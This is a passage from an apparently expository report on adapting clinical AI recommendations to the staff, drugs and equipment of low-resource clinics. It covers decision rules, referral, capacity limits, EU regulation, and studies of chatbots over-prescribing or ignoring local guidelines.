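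But shared failures make backups less useful. If either of two drugs would do, a clinic lacks both on 1% of days when shortages are independent and on about 5% with the unreliable truck. The next table compares these cases with the two extremes.

| How the shortages relate | All six items present | At least one of two substitutes present |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | 40% | 100% |
| They are independent | 53% | 99% |
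| They share some failures, as with the truck | 69% | 95% |
| They always coincide | 90% | 90% |

Multiplying the separate percentages therefore tends to underestimate how often a full package of care is available and overestimate how often a fallback is available when needed. The second mistake seems more dangerous, because health workers turn to the fallback when something has already gone wrong. In the truck example, the substitute is out on only 10% of days overall, but on about 53% of the days when the first drug is missing.

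Baker and colleagues' figures suggest that shortages cluster. If each of the 67 resources had been present at 80.6% of hospitals, the median share, and independently of the others, only about one hospital in two million would have had the full set, but 13 of 173 did. Some hospitals are better supplied than others, so this is clustering between hospitals. It doesn't prove that one hospital's shortages fall on the same days.

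A hospital with daily stock records can avoid the assumption by counting the days on which all six items were present. Without such records, it can check which items share a supplier, a refrigerator, a power line or a budget, and treat those items as likely to fail together. Staff and supplies can also be unavailable at the same time. A hospital may have oxygen on 90% of shifts and a nurse who can monitor a patient on 90% of shifts, but a power cut at night can make the nurse busiest just when the oxygen fails.

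### Whether labels would help

Developers could also publish what their system assumes about the places that use it, much as a drug's label describes who should take it. Price regards this as an obvious remedy with serious weaknesses. One is that nobody knew in 2019 what to write on such a label. A good one would let a hospital predict how well the system would work there and what kinds of error to expect, which requires a better understanding of how patients and hospitals vary than anyone had then. He thinks the effort would be difficult but not futile.

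He also expects health workers to ignore the labels, as they often do with drugs and devices. One study he cites found that half of catheter-based heart procedures in American children involved *off-label* use, meaning use outside the conditions a regulator has approved. For stents, the figure was 99%. These numbers suggest that a label won't stop people from using a tool they find helpful. They are weaker evidence of carelessness, because doctors treating children may have no approved device to choose. A rural clinic with no specialist could be in a similar position with AI.

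Price's most important objection is that if a label restricts a system to hospitals like the one that supplied its data, clinics that obey the label can't use the system to get expertise they lack. In a footnote he considers building the limit into the software, so that a system trained only on adults would give no recommendation for a child. Health workers couldn't ignore such a limit, but he notes that it would be hard to build and would still leave the underserved without help.

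Both objections are weaker against a label that lists what each recommendation needs instead of where the system learned it. A program can compare that list with a site profile, so nobody has to read it. The clinic can also keep using the system. In Price's chemotherapy example, the software would warn that the powerful combination needs trained oncology nurses, but it could still advise a community hospital about gentler drugs. The label would also have to list the model's inputs, such as blood tests.

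His first objection remains, because somebody has to know what each treatment needs. For well-known treatments, developers can start with expert judgement, as Baelani and colleagues did for sepsis. But the way rapid fluid killed children in the FEAST trial surprised the trial's own researchers, so a list based only on expert judgement may omit the item that matters most.

### Legal duties about the setting of use

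European law will make some of this compulsory. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical ones. Article 10(4) requires training and testing data to take into account features "particular to the specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where developers intend the system to be used (European Commission, *Article 10*).

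The duty applies only as far as the system's intended purpose requires, and the developer defines that purpose. A company could name large teaching hospitals as the intended setting and comply without any data from small hospitals. *Recital 122*, a passage from the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says regulators should presume that a system meets this requirement if its data reflect the intended setting. This rewards developers for describing the setting narrowly just as much as for collecting local data. Price's worry about labels that keep AI away from poor clinics applies here too.

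Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to give the organizations that use them instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" (quoted from RGPD's online copy, *Article 13*). They must cover matters such as accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health, and the computing hardware the system needs. The article doesn't explicitly require the instructions to list the nurses, monitors or rescue treatment that a recommendation depends on. A hospital might argue that missing supporting care is a foreseeable danger, so the developer must disclose it, but the provision isn't yet in force and no court has ruled on the question.

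According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including emergency patient triage. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Legislators postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only the standard on quality management had appeared, so developers still have little official guidance on how closely their data must match a setting.

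The second date may never matter for medical devices. The European Commission proposed a reform of its medical device rules on 16 December 2025, and the proposal was still open to change in September 2026, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. The German association of technical inspection companies warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. The association's members have an interest in keeping the rules because they earn money from testing regulated products, but the warning may still be right.

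A clinic outside Europe can't assume that European approval covers its circumstances. Zhou and Gattinger (2024) make this point in *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech*, drawing on WHO's 2021 guidance on AI for health. Poorer countries with few regulators of their own may rely on American or European decisions, and so accept those regulators' assumptions about data, standards and context. A system could therefore meet every requirement of Article 10 for use in Germany and then be used in Zambia on the strength of that approval, without anyone considering the setting it was intended for.

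In 2024, WHO published separate, non-binding guidance on large multi-modal models, its term for general-purpose models that can take in text, images and other kinds of data. It recommends that developers involve health workers and patients from early in design and build models for well-defined tasks. It also expects organizations that deploy a model to keep it out of settings it doesn't suit, which is hard to do without a record of what their site has. For models used on a large scale, WHO wants governments to require independent audits after release, with published results broken down by type of user, such as by age, race or disability. Auditors who also broke down results by level of facility could find out whether a model's advice works as well in a rural clinic as in a teaching hospital.

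## Choosing the best option that can be carried out

Once the software has a record of what a clinic can provide, it still has to choose among the remaining options. The rule for doing so is short:

best feasible option = the option *a* in F(x, s) with the highest E[U | a, x, s]

Here *x* is the patient, *s* is the site, and F(x, s) is the set of feasible options. *U* is the value of the outcome, for example 1 if the patient survives and 0 if not. E[U | a, x, s] is the average value of choosing option *a* for such a patient at such a site.

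The site affects both which options are available and the outcomes to expect from each. A program that takes a leading hospital's ranked list and deletes whatever the clinic lacks accounts only for availability. It still ranks the remaining options by how well they work at the leading hospital.

### Why deleting unavailable items isn't enough

Suppose a disease has two treatments. Treatment A cures 70% of patients, and its side effects kill 2% if staff monitor the patients and 20% if they don't. Treatment B cures 60%, and its side effects kill 1% with or without monitoring. A treatment succeeds if the patient is cured and survives the side effects. Suppose also that each treatment's side effects are equally likely to kill patients whether or not it would cure them.

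- A with monitoring succeeds in 0.70 × 0.98 = 68.6% of patients.
- A without monitoring succeeds in 0.70 × 0.80 = 56.0%.
- B succeeds in 0.60 × 0.99 = 59.4%.

A clinic stocks both drugs, A and B, but has nobody to monitor patients. Deleting the drugs it lacks would leave A at the top of the list, although B would succeed in about three more patients out of every 100. This example adds numbers to Price's chemotherapy example. The simplest way to prevent this error is to list "A with monitoring" and "A without monitoring" as separate options, each with its own expected outcome. The first isn't feasible at this clinic, and the second ranks below B.

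Many clinics can monitor some patients but not others. If *p* is the chance that staff will be able to monitor this patient, A is better when

0.686p + 0.560(1 − p) > 0.594

which works out to p > 0.034 ÷ 0.126, or about 27%. A clinic doesn't need reliable monitoring to justify A in this example. It needs monitoring a little more than a quarter of the time.

That figure depends on a value judgement. Counting only cures treats a patient who survives with the disease as no better off than one who dies of side effects. That is reasonable for a cancer that is soon fatal, but not for an illness that people can live with for years. If surviving uncured is worth half as much as being cured, A scores 0.833 with monitoring and 0.680 without, B scores 0.792, and the break-even rises to 73%. A clinic that can monitor half its patients should then switch from A to B, even though the drugs and the clinic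 are the same. The software therefore has to show how it values each outcome, and the health worker may need to ask how the patient values them.

### When a test is worth ordering

Before choosing a drug, the clinic might also find out whether it can monitor this patient, perhaps by phoning the ward. It could then give A if it can and B otherwise.

| Chance of monitoring | Always give A | Always give B | Ask first, then choose |
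|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.0% | 59.4% | 59.4% |
| 27% | 59.4% | 59.4% | 61.9% |
| 50% | 62.3% | 59.4% | 64.0% |
| 100% | 68.6% | 59.4% | 68.6% |

The phone call helps most at the break-even point, where it adds about 2.5 successes per 100 patients. It adds nothing at either end of the range, where the staff already know the answer.

Similarly, a medical test is worth ordering only if at least one possible result would change what the site does. The value of a test is the expected outcome if the health worker chooses an action after seeing the result, minus the expected outcome if they choose without it. If the same action would be best whatever the result, that difference is zero, and the patient pays and waits without benefit.

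Suppose 30% of patients with an infection have a resistant strain. Drug X cures 90% of ordinary infections and 40% of resistant ones, while drug Y cures 80% of both. A perfectly accurate test would let staff give X to patients with the ordinary strain and Y to the rest, curing 87%. Without the test, their best choice is Y for everyone, which cures 80%, so testing leads to seven more cures per 100 patients. If the clinic has no Y, everyone gets X whatever the test shows, so the cure rate is 75% with or without testing.

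A program trained at a hospital with both drugs would learn to order this test routinely. Deleting Y from its list of treatments wouldn't stop it from recommending the test, because the clinic can still do it. The program has to check what the clinic could do after each test.

Besides giving drugs, staff might act on a result by isolating a patient, stopping a useless treatment or telling a family what to expect. If a hospital two hours away stocks drug Y, a positive result could justify sending the patient there. A ministry of health may also want the result for tracking an outbreak. The result has to arrive while someone can still act on it. If a third of patients have gone home by then and nobody can reach them, the test has lost about a third of its value.

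### Referral is an option too

Referral is an easy recommendation to make because a clinic can almost always tell a patient to go somewhere else. Whether the patient gets there is another matter. If *c* is the chance that the patient completes the journey,

value of referring = c × (outcome after arriving, given the delay) + (1 − c) × (outcome without arriving)

Suppose 95% of patients survive if they reach the hospital, 90% survive if the clinic treats them itself, and 70% survive with no treatment. Referring everyone without treating them beats local treatment only if more than 80% complete the journey. If half do, survival is 82.5%, compared with 90% if the clinic had treated everyone. But if the clinic also treats everyone who doesn't go, survival rises to 92.5%, so the plan for patients who stay behind matters more here than the quality of the hospital.

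WHO recommends hospital treatment for babies under two months old with signs of a serious bacterial infection, but families often do not go. Since 2015, WHO has also had a simpler antibiotic regimen for use outside hospital when referral "is not feasible". *Feasibility of implementing the World Health Organization case management guideline*, a study from Malawi, explains that this includes families who are unwilling to go as well as those who cannot. Their reasons include distance, the cost of travel and treatment, the need for a relative's permission, and doubts about the quality of care. In rural Bangladesh, referral was not feasible for 160 of 192 families, according to *Caregiver acceptability of the guidelines for managing young infants*, and some had previously received poor care at the hospital.

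*Implementation research to increase treatment coverage of possible serious bacterial infections* (Ariff, Soofi and colleagues, 2022) reports similar figures from ten clinics in two rural districts of Pakistan. Health workers there advised the families of 937 babies to go to hospital, and 83% refused, even though the clinics offered an ambulance at minimal charge. Refusal depended heavily on how ill the baby was. Families accepted referral for 94% of critically ill babies, 11% of those with a severe infection that was not yet critical, and 3% of newborns whose only sign was fast breathing. A single completion rate for the site would have been far too low for critically ill babies and too high for the rest. Software would need a rate for each level of severity, or the health worker could ask the family whether they would go.

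Six of the 781 babies who stayed at the clinics died (0.8%), compared with 12 of the 156 who went to hospital (7.7%). More than half of the babies in the hospital group were critically ill, so the comparison is almost no evidence of which place was better. A program trained on these records might still learn that hospitals are dangerous.

Only a randomized trial could settle that, and researchers have now run one for the less severe cases. *Inpatient versus outpatient management of young infants with a single low-mortality-risk sign* (Baqui, Shahidullah and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 7,001 babies in six countries in Africa and Asia, randomly assigned to two groups. One group received at least seven days of injections in hospital. The other had two days of injections as outpatients and seven days of oral amoxicillin at home. The share with a poor outcome was almost identical, at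 7.8% in the hospital group and 7.7% in the home group, but 23 babies died in the hospital group and nine in the home group. The researchers suggest that the babies at home may have avoided infections that spread in hospitals.

Guideline writers had offered home treatment as a fallback for families who couldn't get to hospital. For babies with one of three low-risk signs, it appears to be at least as good as hospital treatment, so software that always ranked it second would send their families on expensive journeys for no benefit. The result applies only to these babies, and it depends on hospital staff having examined each baby first, since the researchers excluded those with any other sign of serious infection.

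Treatment before a referral can affect whether the patient completes the referral. Community health workers in Africa can't inject drugs for severe malaria, but they can give a child a suppository of artesunate, which kills the parasites quickly, and send the child to hospital for full treatment. A randomized trial found that the suppositories reduced deaths among young children with severe malaria by 26%. Hetzel, Okitawutshu and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of rectal artesunate as pre-referral treatment for severe malaria in children*, later followed 6,286 children in three countries as health services introduced the drug.

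| | Democratic Republic of the Congo | Nigeria | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed referral | 65% | 41% | 57% |
| Arrived the same or next day | 48% | 33% | 50% |
| Died, before the drug's introduction | 6.6% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| Died, after its introduction | 6.7% | 16.1% | 0.7% |

Deaths did not fall in any of the three countries. In Congo and Nigeria, children who received the suppository were less likely to complete the referral, possibly because they seemed better. None of the 177 children whom researchers monitored in Nigerian referral hospitals received the course of tablets that should follow the injections.

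These figures don't show that the drug is harmful or useless. Health workers gave it more often to children with convulsions, who were probably sicker, and other illnesses may have contributed to the deaths in Nigeria. A reply, *The CARAMAL study could not assess the effectiveness of rectal artesunate*, argues that the drug is safe, reduces the number of parasites about 10,000-fold within 48 hours and gives the family time to travel. It also acknowledges that the largest trial's result was not statistically significant when researchers counted every child in it. The drug probably does help a child who then gets full treatment. For software, the more useful finding is that giving artesunate can make the family less likely to complete the referral. The program should remind the health worker to tell the family to travel even if the child improves.

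### When patients compete for the same staff

So far each patient's options have been independent of everyone else's. But a nurse can answer only one alert at a time, so a recommendation that is feasible for any one patient may not be feasible for all of them at once.

Researchers often judge a model that raises alerts by its *net benefit*, which gives credit for true alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones:

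net benefit = (true alerts ÷ n) − (false alerts ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

where *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the model's alert threshold. The threshold also sets the penalty. As *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* explains, if missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, a patient should have the procedure when the risk exceeds 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20%. Each false alert then counts a quarter as much as a true one. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* adds that different patients and clinicians can have different thresholds. Sites can too. If a procedure is riskier at a clinic that lacks supporting care, an unnecessary one does more harm there and the threshold should be higher.

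Suppose that, at a 20% risk threshold, a model flags 150 of 1,000 patients, 60 of them correctly. Its net benefit is 0.060 − 0.090 × 0.25 = 0.0375, equivalent to 37.5 true alerts and no false ones per 1,000 patients. This assumes staff can respond to all 150 alerts. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) proposes calculating the *realized* net benefit, which counts only what a hospital can achieve within its limits. If staff can answer only the 50 alerts with the highest predicted risk, and 30 of those are true, the realized net benefit is 0.030 − 0.020 × 0.25 = 0.025. This is a third lower than if they could answer all 150, although the model's predictions are equally accurate in both cases.

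Singh and colleagues distinguish an absolute limit, such as three intensive care beds, from a relative one, where a hospital may be able to add capacity by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk. Converting beds recovers some of the lost benefit but increases the penalty for each false alert. In the invented example, suppose staff could work overtime to answer 40 more alerts, of which 16 are true. If overtime doubles the penalty for a false alert to 0.5, those 40 alerts add 0.016 − 0.024 × 0.5 = 0.004.

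| Alerts that staff answer | True | False | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 60 | 90 | 0.0375 |
| The 50 with the highest risk | 30 | 20 | 0.0250 |
| Those 50, plus 40 in overtime | 46 | 44 | 0.0290 |
| 50 at random | 20 | 30 | 0.0125 |

The last row may be the most realistic for many wards. Staff can pick the top 50 only if they can see all the alerts at once, but patients arrive through the day and a nurse usually deals with whoever is there. If the order of arrival is unrelated to risk, the hospital gets only half the benefit it would get from answering the same number of alerts in order of risk. One remedy is to set the threshold based on how many alerts staff can handle, as *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* does for end-of-life care. That study also accounts for patients whom clinicians would have helped without an alert, so it counts only the benefit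 the model adds.

Even rich hospitals run into these limits. *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020) studied a model at Stanford Hospital that predicts which patients may die within a year, so that doctors can talk to them about the care they would want. The study used data from 178 admissions to simulate 5,000 days on a service that admits about nine patients a day. In the simulation, the hospital got just under half of the benefit possible with unlimited time if doctors had time for one such conversation a day, and nearly all of it if they had time for five.

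Many patients also went home before the doctors had finished planning. If planning took two days on average, this alone reduced the benefit to about 75%. With a limit of three patients a day and a tenth of patients declining, it fell to about 66%. Following up half of the missed patients after they left hospital brought it back to 76%. This follow-up helped more than adding one more conversation a day on the ward, whatever capacity the hospital started with. Jung and colleagues measure benefit in health spending, which they accept is a poor substitute for whether patients get the care they want. Before buying a better model, a small clinic can use the same method to estimate, from a few months of its own records, how much of its current model's advice its staff could act on.

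### Choosing whom to treat on a fixed budget

A clinic with too few doses for everyone should rank patients by expected gain rather than by risk. Expected gain is the difference between a patient's expected outcomes with and without treatment. The patient at highest risk isn't always the one who would gain most, since some patients are too ill to be helped and others would recover anyway.

Economists and statisticians have worked out the best rule for a treatment that reaches only a share *κ* of the population:

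treat a patient if gain(x) > τ

where the cutoff *τ* is the lowest value, zero or above, at which the share of people treated is no more than κ. With enough doses for everyone who would benefit, τ is zero. As doses get scarcer, τ rises. Alex Luedtke and Mark van der Laan analysed this rule in 2016, including what to do when several people tie at the cutoff and there aren't enough doses for all of them. The answer is to hold a lottery among them.

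Bhattacharya and Dupas (2008), in *Inferring Welfare Maximizing Treatment Assignment under Budget Constraints*, applied the same idea to subsidies for mosquito nets in western Kenya. Using data from a randomized experiment, they estimated that allocating the subsidies by wealth, the presence of children and possession of a bank account would raise their use by about 17 percentage points over random allocation and about 9 points over allocation by wealth alone. This is a large improvement from three facts that a health worker could collect in a minute, although families who use a subsidy to buy a net may not sleep under it.

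A second Kenyan example was less encouraging. Montoya, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation and Evaluation of the Resource-Constrained Optimal Dynamic Treatment Rule*, used Luedtke and van der Laan's method on a trial of 1,189 people starting HIV treatment. Some received 400 Kenyan shillings for each on-time clinic visit. The share of people still in care after a year with the virus under control was about 10 percentage points higher with the payments. The researchers estimated that everyone would benefit from being paid, so they had to work out whom to pay if there wasn't enough money for everyone.

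The estimated gain depended on whether a patient walked more than 5 km to the clinic, was self-employed or worked for wages. It ranged from 7 to 25 points, and the four groups with the largest gains all walked more than 5 km. With money for 10% of patients, or about 119 people, all 87 patients who walked that far would be paid under the rule. A lottery among the 373 people in the next group would fill the other 32 places, giving each person about a one in 12 chance.

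Paying 10% of patients under such a rule raised the overall success rate by an estimated 1.6 points, whereas a lottery would be expected to raise it by about 1.0. But across all the budget levels they examined, Montoya and colleagues couldn't rule out that the rule was no better than a lottery. The large estimated gains came from only 87 people. A program that relied on such data to rank patients might be choosing almost at random, while giving the people it turned away the impression that there was a reason. Similarly, in the Kenyan fertilizer trials, the farmers' recorded characteristics explained very little about who profited.

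The rule needs adjusting when patients use different amounts of a resource. *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs* (Sun, Munro and colleagues, 2021) shows that the best approach is still a cutoff, but on a priority score that weighs a patient's gain against the amount of the resource used. Suppose intensive care would raise one patient's chance of survival by 10 points but take five days, and another's by 6 points but take two. The first patient gains 2 points per day in the bed and the second gains 3, so the second should have priority if other patients are waiting for the bed.

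*Individualized treatment rules under stochastic treatment cost constraints* (Qiu, Carone and Luedtke, 2022) extends the method to cases where a decision-maker can only encourage people to take a treatment, much as a clinic can only refer babies to a hospital. A clinic that knows half of its families will refuse can refer more babies than the hospital has beds for, but it risks more families accepting than usual.

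All of these rules carry that risk, because they usually keep within the limit only on average. In *Optimal regimes with limited resources* (2024), the standard rule meets its limit "in expectation", which suits an annual budget better than a ward with a fixed number of beds. If a ward has three beds available each day and a cutoff selects three patients a day on average, it will select more than three on about 35% of days, assuming patients arrive independently. Staff therefore need a plan for any patients beyond the third.

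### When nobody knows the local outcomes

Every calculation in this section needs figures that low-resource hospitals seldom have, such as how often treatment A kills patients who aren't monitored. The leading hospital monitors everyone, so its results don't apply to a ward without monitoring, and the clinic may never have recorded its deaths. Critics could reasonably say that a formula with invented numbers is worse than a doctor's judgement because it looks more precise.

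If a program recommends A everywhere without estimating the death rate for unmonitored patients, it is in effect applying the 2% rate from the hospital with monitoring, which is probably the least plausible figure available. It would be more honest to use a range of rates and see whether the recommendation changes.

Suppose doctors who know such wards think that between 5% and 30% of unmonitored patients would die of A's side effects.

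| Chance of monitoring | A succeeds | B succeeds | A is better if unmonitored toxic deaths are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66.6% to 68.4% | 59.4% | Any rate |
| 50% | 58.8% to 67.6% | 59.4% | 28% |
| 10% | 51.0% to 66.7% | 59.4% | 17% |
| 0% | 49.0% to 66.5% | 59.4% | 15% |

A ward that can monitor 90% of its patients should choose A whatever the missing figure is. A ward that can monitor 50% should also choose A, unless the true figure is near the top of the range. At 10% or less, the best choice is uncertain. The last column is probably the most useful thing to show a health worker, who may not know the exact death rate but may have a fair idea whether it is more or less than one in six.

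When the range extends to both sides of the break-even point, the software could pick the option with the better worst case. At a 50% chance of monitoring, that is B, which avoids a possible loss of less than one success per 100 patients but gives up a possible gain of about eight. A less cautious method, *minimax regret*, picks the option whose largest possible mistake is smaller. It chooses A at 50%. At 10% it narrowly chooses B, because wrongly choosing A could lose 8.4 successes per 100 patients and wrongly choosing B could lose 7.3. When the difference is this small, the software should report that neither option is clearly better and leave the choice to the local guideline or the patient.

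Cost ranges can mislead unless the options are compared under the same assumptions. Jung and colleagues raised and lowered each of their four cost estimates by 10% and found that the expected cost per patient under the Stanford model ran from $15,800 to $19,300. Their central estimates imply a cost of about $19,100 if nobody had the conversation, but the assumptions that raise the model's cost to $19,300 also raise the cost of doing nothing to about $21,000. Comparing the model's range with the $19,100 figure could therefore mislead a reader into thinking the model might be useless.

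Ranges work well when there are two or three options and one or two unknown figures. A patient with HIV, tuberculosis and kidney disease might have dozens of options with hardly any local data on them, and for most of these, a range that reflected the uncertainty would be too wide to use for ranking. The software can still remove impossible options and flag missing supporting care for such a patient, but it shouldn't present any option as the best.

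The calculation can also show which figure is worth collecting. In the example, a clinic with little monitoring would learn most by counting toxic deaths among its patients on A. But good figures take time to collect. The trial of home treatment for babies enrolled patients for almost three years. Routine records cost less, but they can easily mislead when the sickest patients get different care, as in the Pakistani and Congolese figures. To compare A and B properly, a clinic would have to assign some patients at random, which would be ethical only while it didn't know which was better.

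## Giving a language model the site's limits

Many AI assistants that health workers now use are language models, which write advice without working out the expected outcome of each option, so a developer can't simply enter a clinic's death rates into one. The developer can instead describe the clinic to the model, supply local guidelines, restrict the drugs it may recommend, or have it learn from local prescriptions. How much of this help a model needs depends on what it recommends without it.

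### What models recommend by default

Si, Meng and colleagues tested ERNIE Bot 3.5, a Chinese chatbot made by Baidu, between December 2023 and April 2024 for *Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases*. Two people trained to play patients consulted it 384 times, describing asthma in half the consultations and unstable angina, a dangerous form of chest pain, in the other half. They followed a fixed script but varied six facts about the patient, including age, wealth and whether the patient lived in a city or the countryside.

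ERNIE Bot made the right diagnosis in 77.3% of consultations and recommended a correct drug in 94.3%. But it asked for at least one unnecessary laboratory test in 91.9% and recommended an inappropriate drug in 57.8%. On average, it recommended three tests and four drugs per consultation. The researchers judged necessity by clinical guidelines, not by whether a clinic could provide the tests. The excess would still be the biggest problem in a clinic that has few tests and whose patients pay for each one.

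In February 2025 the researchers ran 40 similar consultations with each of two newer models and with primary-care clinicians in Luohe, a city in central China.

| | Local clinicians | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 25% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Correct drug | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| At least one unnecessary test | 35% | 92.5% | 100% |
| At least one inappropriate drug | 20% | 67.5% | 60% |
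| Average number of drugs | 0.7 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

The clinicians' restraint isn't worth copying, since they missed three out of four diagnoses. The chatbots' perfect scores for drugs are also less impressive than they look, because a list of five or six drugs is quite likely to include a correct one.

ERNIE Bot ordered more tests and drugs for wealthier patients (an average of 3.26 tests and 4.45 drugs) than for poorer ones (2.93 and 3.73). Si and colleagues treat this as a worrying disparity, but it also suggests that the model can take money into account. Living in the countryside made no detectable difference to any measure, so a developer can't count on a model to infer from a rural address that tests are hard to get.

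Telling a model about the country in general terms may not help much either. *Quality and Accountability of ChatGPT in Health Care* reports that GPT-3.5, when asked in August 2023 to act as a doctor in a low- or middle-income country, still suggested unnecessary or harmful drugs in 23 of 27 consultations. The study didn't run the same consultations without that instruction, so the instruction may have helped a little.

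Newer models still have this problem. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared how models and physicians decided whether a patient should manage at home, visit a clinic, or have tests or a referral. The physicians kept both harm and unnecessary care low. The models varied, and some recommended self-care much less often than the physicians did.

The most detailed figures on newer models come from Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*. They used *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians with separate American and international editions. They built 731 patient cases from points on which the editions disagree, and wrote an American and an international version of each case. They tested seven Gemini models, the newest being Gemini 3.8 Flash, and told each model the patient's region. The table gives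 the average share of answers that followed the edition for that region, calculated from the averages and differences they report.

| What the model received | American cases | International cases |
|---|---|---|
| Region only | 69% | 58% |
| Region and web search | 69% | 62% |
| Region and the matching guideline | 82% | 77% |

On international cases, the models sometimes used local terms, such as the British emergency number 999, but still applied American criteria for diagnosis or treatment. This could be worse than an obviously foreign answer, because a health worker may assume from the local wording that the advice is local too.

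The international edition draws mainly on guidelines from Britain, Europe and other rich regions, so the 11-point gap is mostly between rich countries. The study therefore can't show how the models would do at a clinic without a laboratory. Another language model graded the answers, but it agreed exactly with physicians on 89% of a separate set of cases.

*Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance* (2025) provides similar evidence from outside medicine. It tested models' advice on computing careers in ten African countries. Several models gave generic advice that ignored the local infrastructure, even though the prompt named the country. Llama, an open model, did somewhat better and mentioned local companies and government programmes.

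### What users of AI Consult noticed

Penda Health's assistant, AI Consult, is an early example of a model given local instructions and put into everyday use. Obong’o and colleagues studied its first version, which ran on GPT-4 at 16 Kenyan clinics from February to October 2024. Clinicians used it in 56,050 of 258,106 visits. When a clinician pressed a button, the software sent GPT-4 the record of the current visit and one of four prompts. The record included symptoms, test results and prescriptions but not what the clinic had in stock, so the prompt had to supply the local context.

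Penda's team tested the prompts on representative cases before launch and concluded that the instructions about local context were the most important safeguard. They also found that overly long instructions made the answers less flexible, less broad and less accurate. They didn't publish measurements of this effect, so it remains an experienced team's impression, but later experiments with other models suggest the same.

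The researchers then interviewed clinicians and other staff. Users said the assistant not only suggested unavailable drugs and unusual tests, but also sometimes overlooked local patterns of antibiotic resistance or departed from Kenyan protocols, for example on fluids for dehydration and on diabetes drugs. Four people said the assistant misidentified medicines. One said it might classify Zefcolin, a cough syrup sold locally, as an antibiotic.

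Interviews can't show how often this happened, and users can report only the errors they noticed. Most users valued the advice, and experts who reviewed the tool also found it largely suited to the local context. Clinicians rated fewer than a third of the answers and gave a thumbs up to 99.5% of those. They asked for closer agreement with the Ministry of Health's protocols.

### Ways to supply the limits

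Developers have at least six ways to fit a model's advice to a site, and they can combine them.

| Method | How it works | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | The prompt summarizes what the site has | Keeping it up to date | Local wording with foreign criteria |
| Guideline retrieval | Software finds relevant local guidance and adds it to the prompt | Building and updating a library | The wrong passage, or none |
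| Permitted drugs | Ordinary code rejects any drug that isn't on a list | A pharmacist's time | A stale list, or a poor choice from a good one |
| Questions to the user | The software asks about stock, staff or money | The health worker's time | It asks too little, or the user skips the question |
| Learning from local cases | A model turns local prescriptions into written rules | Clean records from several dozen patients | It copies bad habits along with good ones |
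| Retraining | Developers change the model's internal parameters | Data, computing and new safety tests | It goes out of date and is slow to correct |

Describing the site's limits in the prompt is the cheapest method. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that AI Consult cost about half a US cent per consultation, with an average input of 670 tokens (words or pieces of words). Another page of instructions would still cost very little, so accuracy limits prompt length more than money does.

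It makes sense for one person to write the description for the whole site, rather than have each clinician write their own. Li and colleagues point out that the quality of a prompt depends on its author's clinical knowledge and free time, and that nobody in an emergency room or a rural clinic has time to keep rewording one. *Generative Language Models for Disease Treatment Recommendations*, a systematic review, found that detailed prompts with more context generally improve advice, so people who are less skilled at writing them tend to get worse answers.

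The review's finding that detail helps seems to contradict Penda's experience, probably because only relevant detail helps and the rest gets in the way. Bergamaschi and colleagues gave their models either a full guideline for the patient's condition or a short extract covering the decision at hand, such as treatment. Every model did better with the extract. On a general set of 3,200 cases, it raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's agreement with the guideline from 83.1% to 96.2%. The full text covers many kinds of patient and stages of illness, and the researchers think the instructions for other patients distract the model. The same probably applies to a site description, so a program could select only the few entries in the site profile that bear on the patient's complaint.

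*Guideline retrieval* automates this selection for medical guidance by searching a library and adding what it finds to the prompt. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could choose up to five of 354 guidelines by title, it picked the right one in 97.3% of treatment cases, in which the diagnosis was usually known or suspected. It picked the right one in only 56.1% of cases where the task was to work out what might be causing the patient's symptoms. Many patients at a small clinic arrive with symptoms and no diagnosis, so retrieval may be least reliable at the start of a visit.

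All seven models did worse with the other region's edition of the guideline, or with an out-of-date edition, than with no guideline at all. A program should therefore check each document's country and date before passing it to the model.

Someone also has to collect the guidelines that the model retrieves. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs a small model on the user's own device. Its developers consider it only as good as the guidelines it can retrieve, and they want to add more protocols from Tanzania and Zanzibar with exact doses and steps. They haven't yet measured how faithful its answers would be in Swahili. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, small models given high-quality context were about as accurate as fine-tuned models nearly seven times their size, at roughly a tenth of the computing cost.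 That test used multiple-choice questions, which are easier to answer from a retrieved passage than questions about a real patient. Even when a system retrieves the right national guideline, the guideline covers what the country recommends and doesn't list what the clinic has in stock.

A list of permitted drugs is the most dependable way to rule out impossible prescriptions, because ordinary code can enforce it whatever the model writes. The code has to recognize brand names, abbreviations and misspellings, or it will reject drugs that the clinic has. The list also needs an entry for "none of these", since a model that must choose a listed drug will choose one even when the patient should go elsewhere. Even with the list, the model may choose poorly among the permitted drugs or pick one that needs monitoring the ward can't provide.

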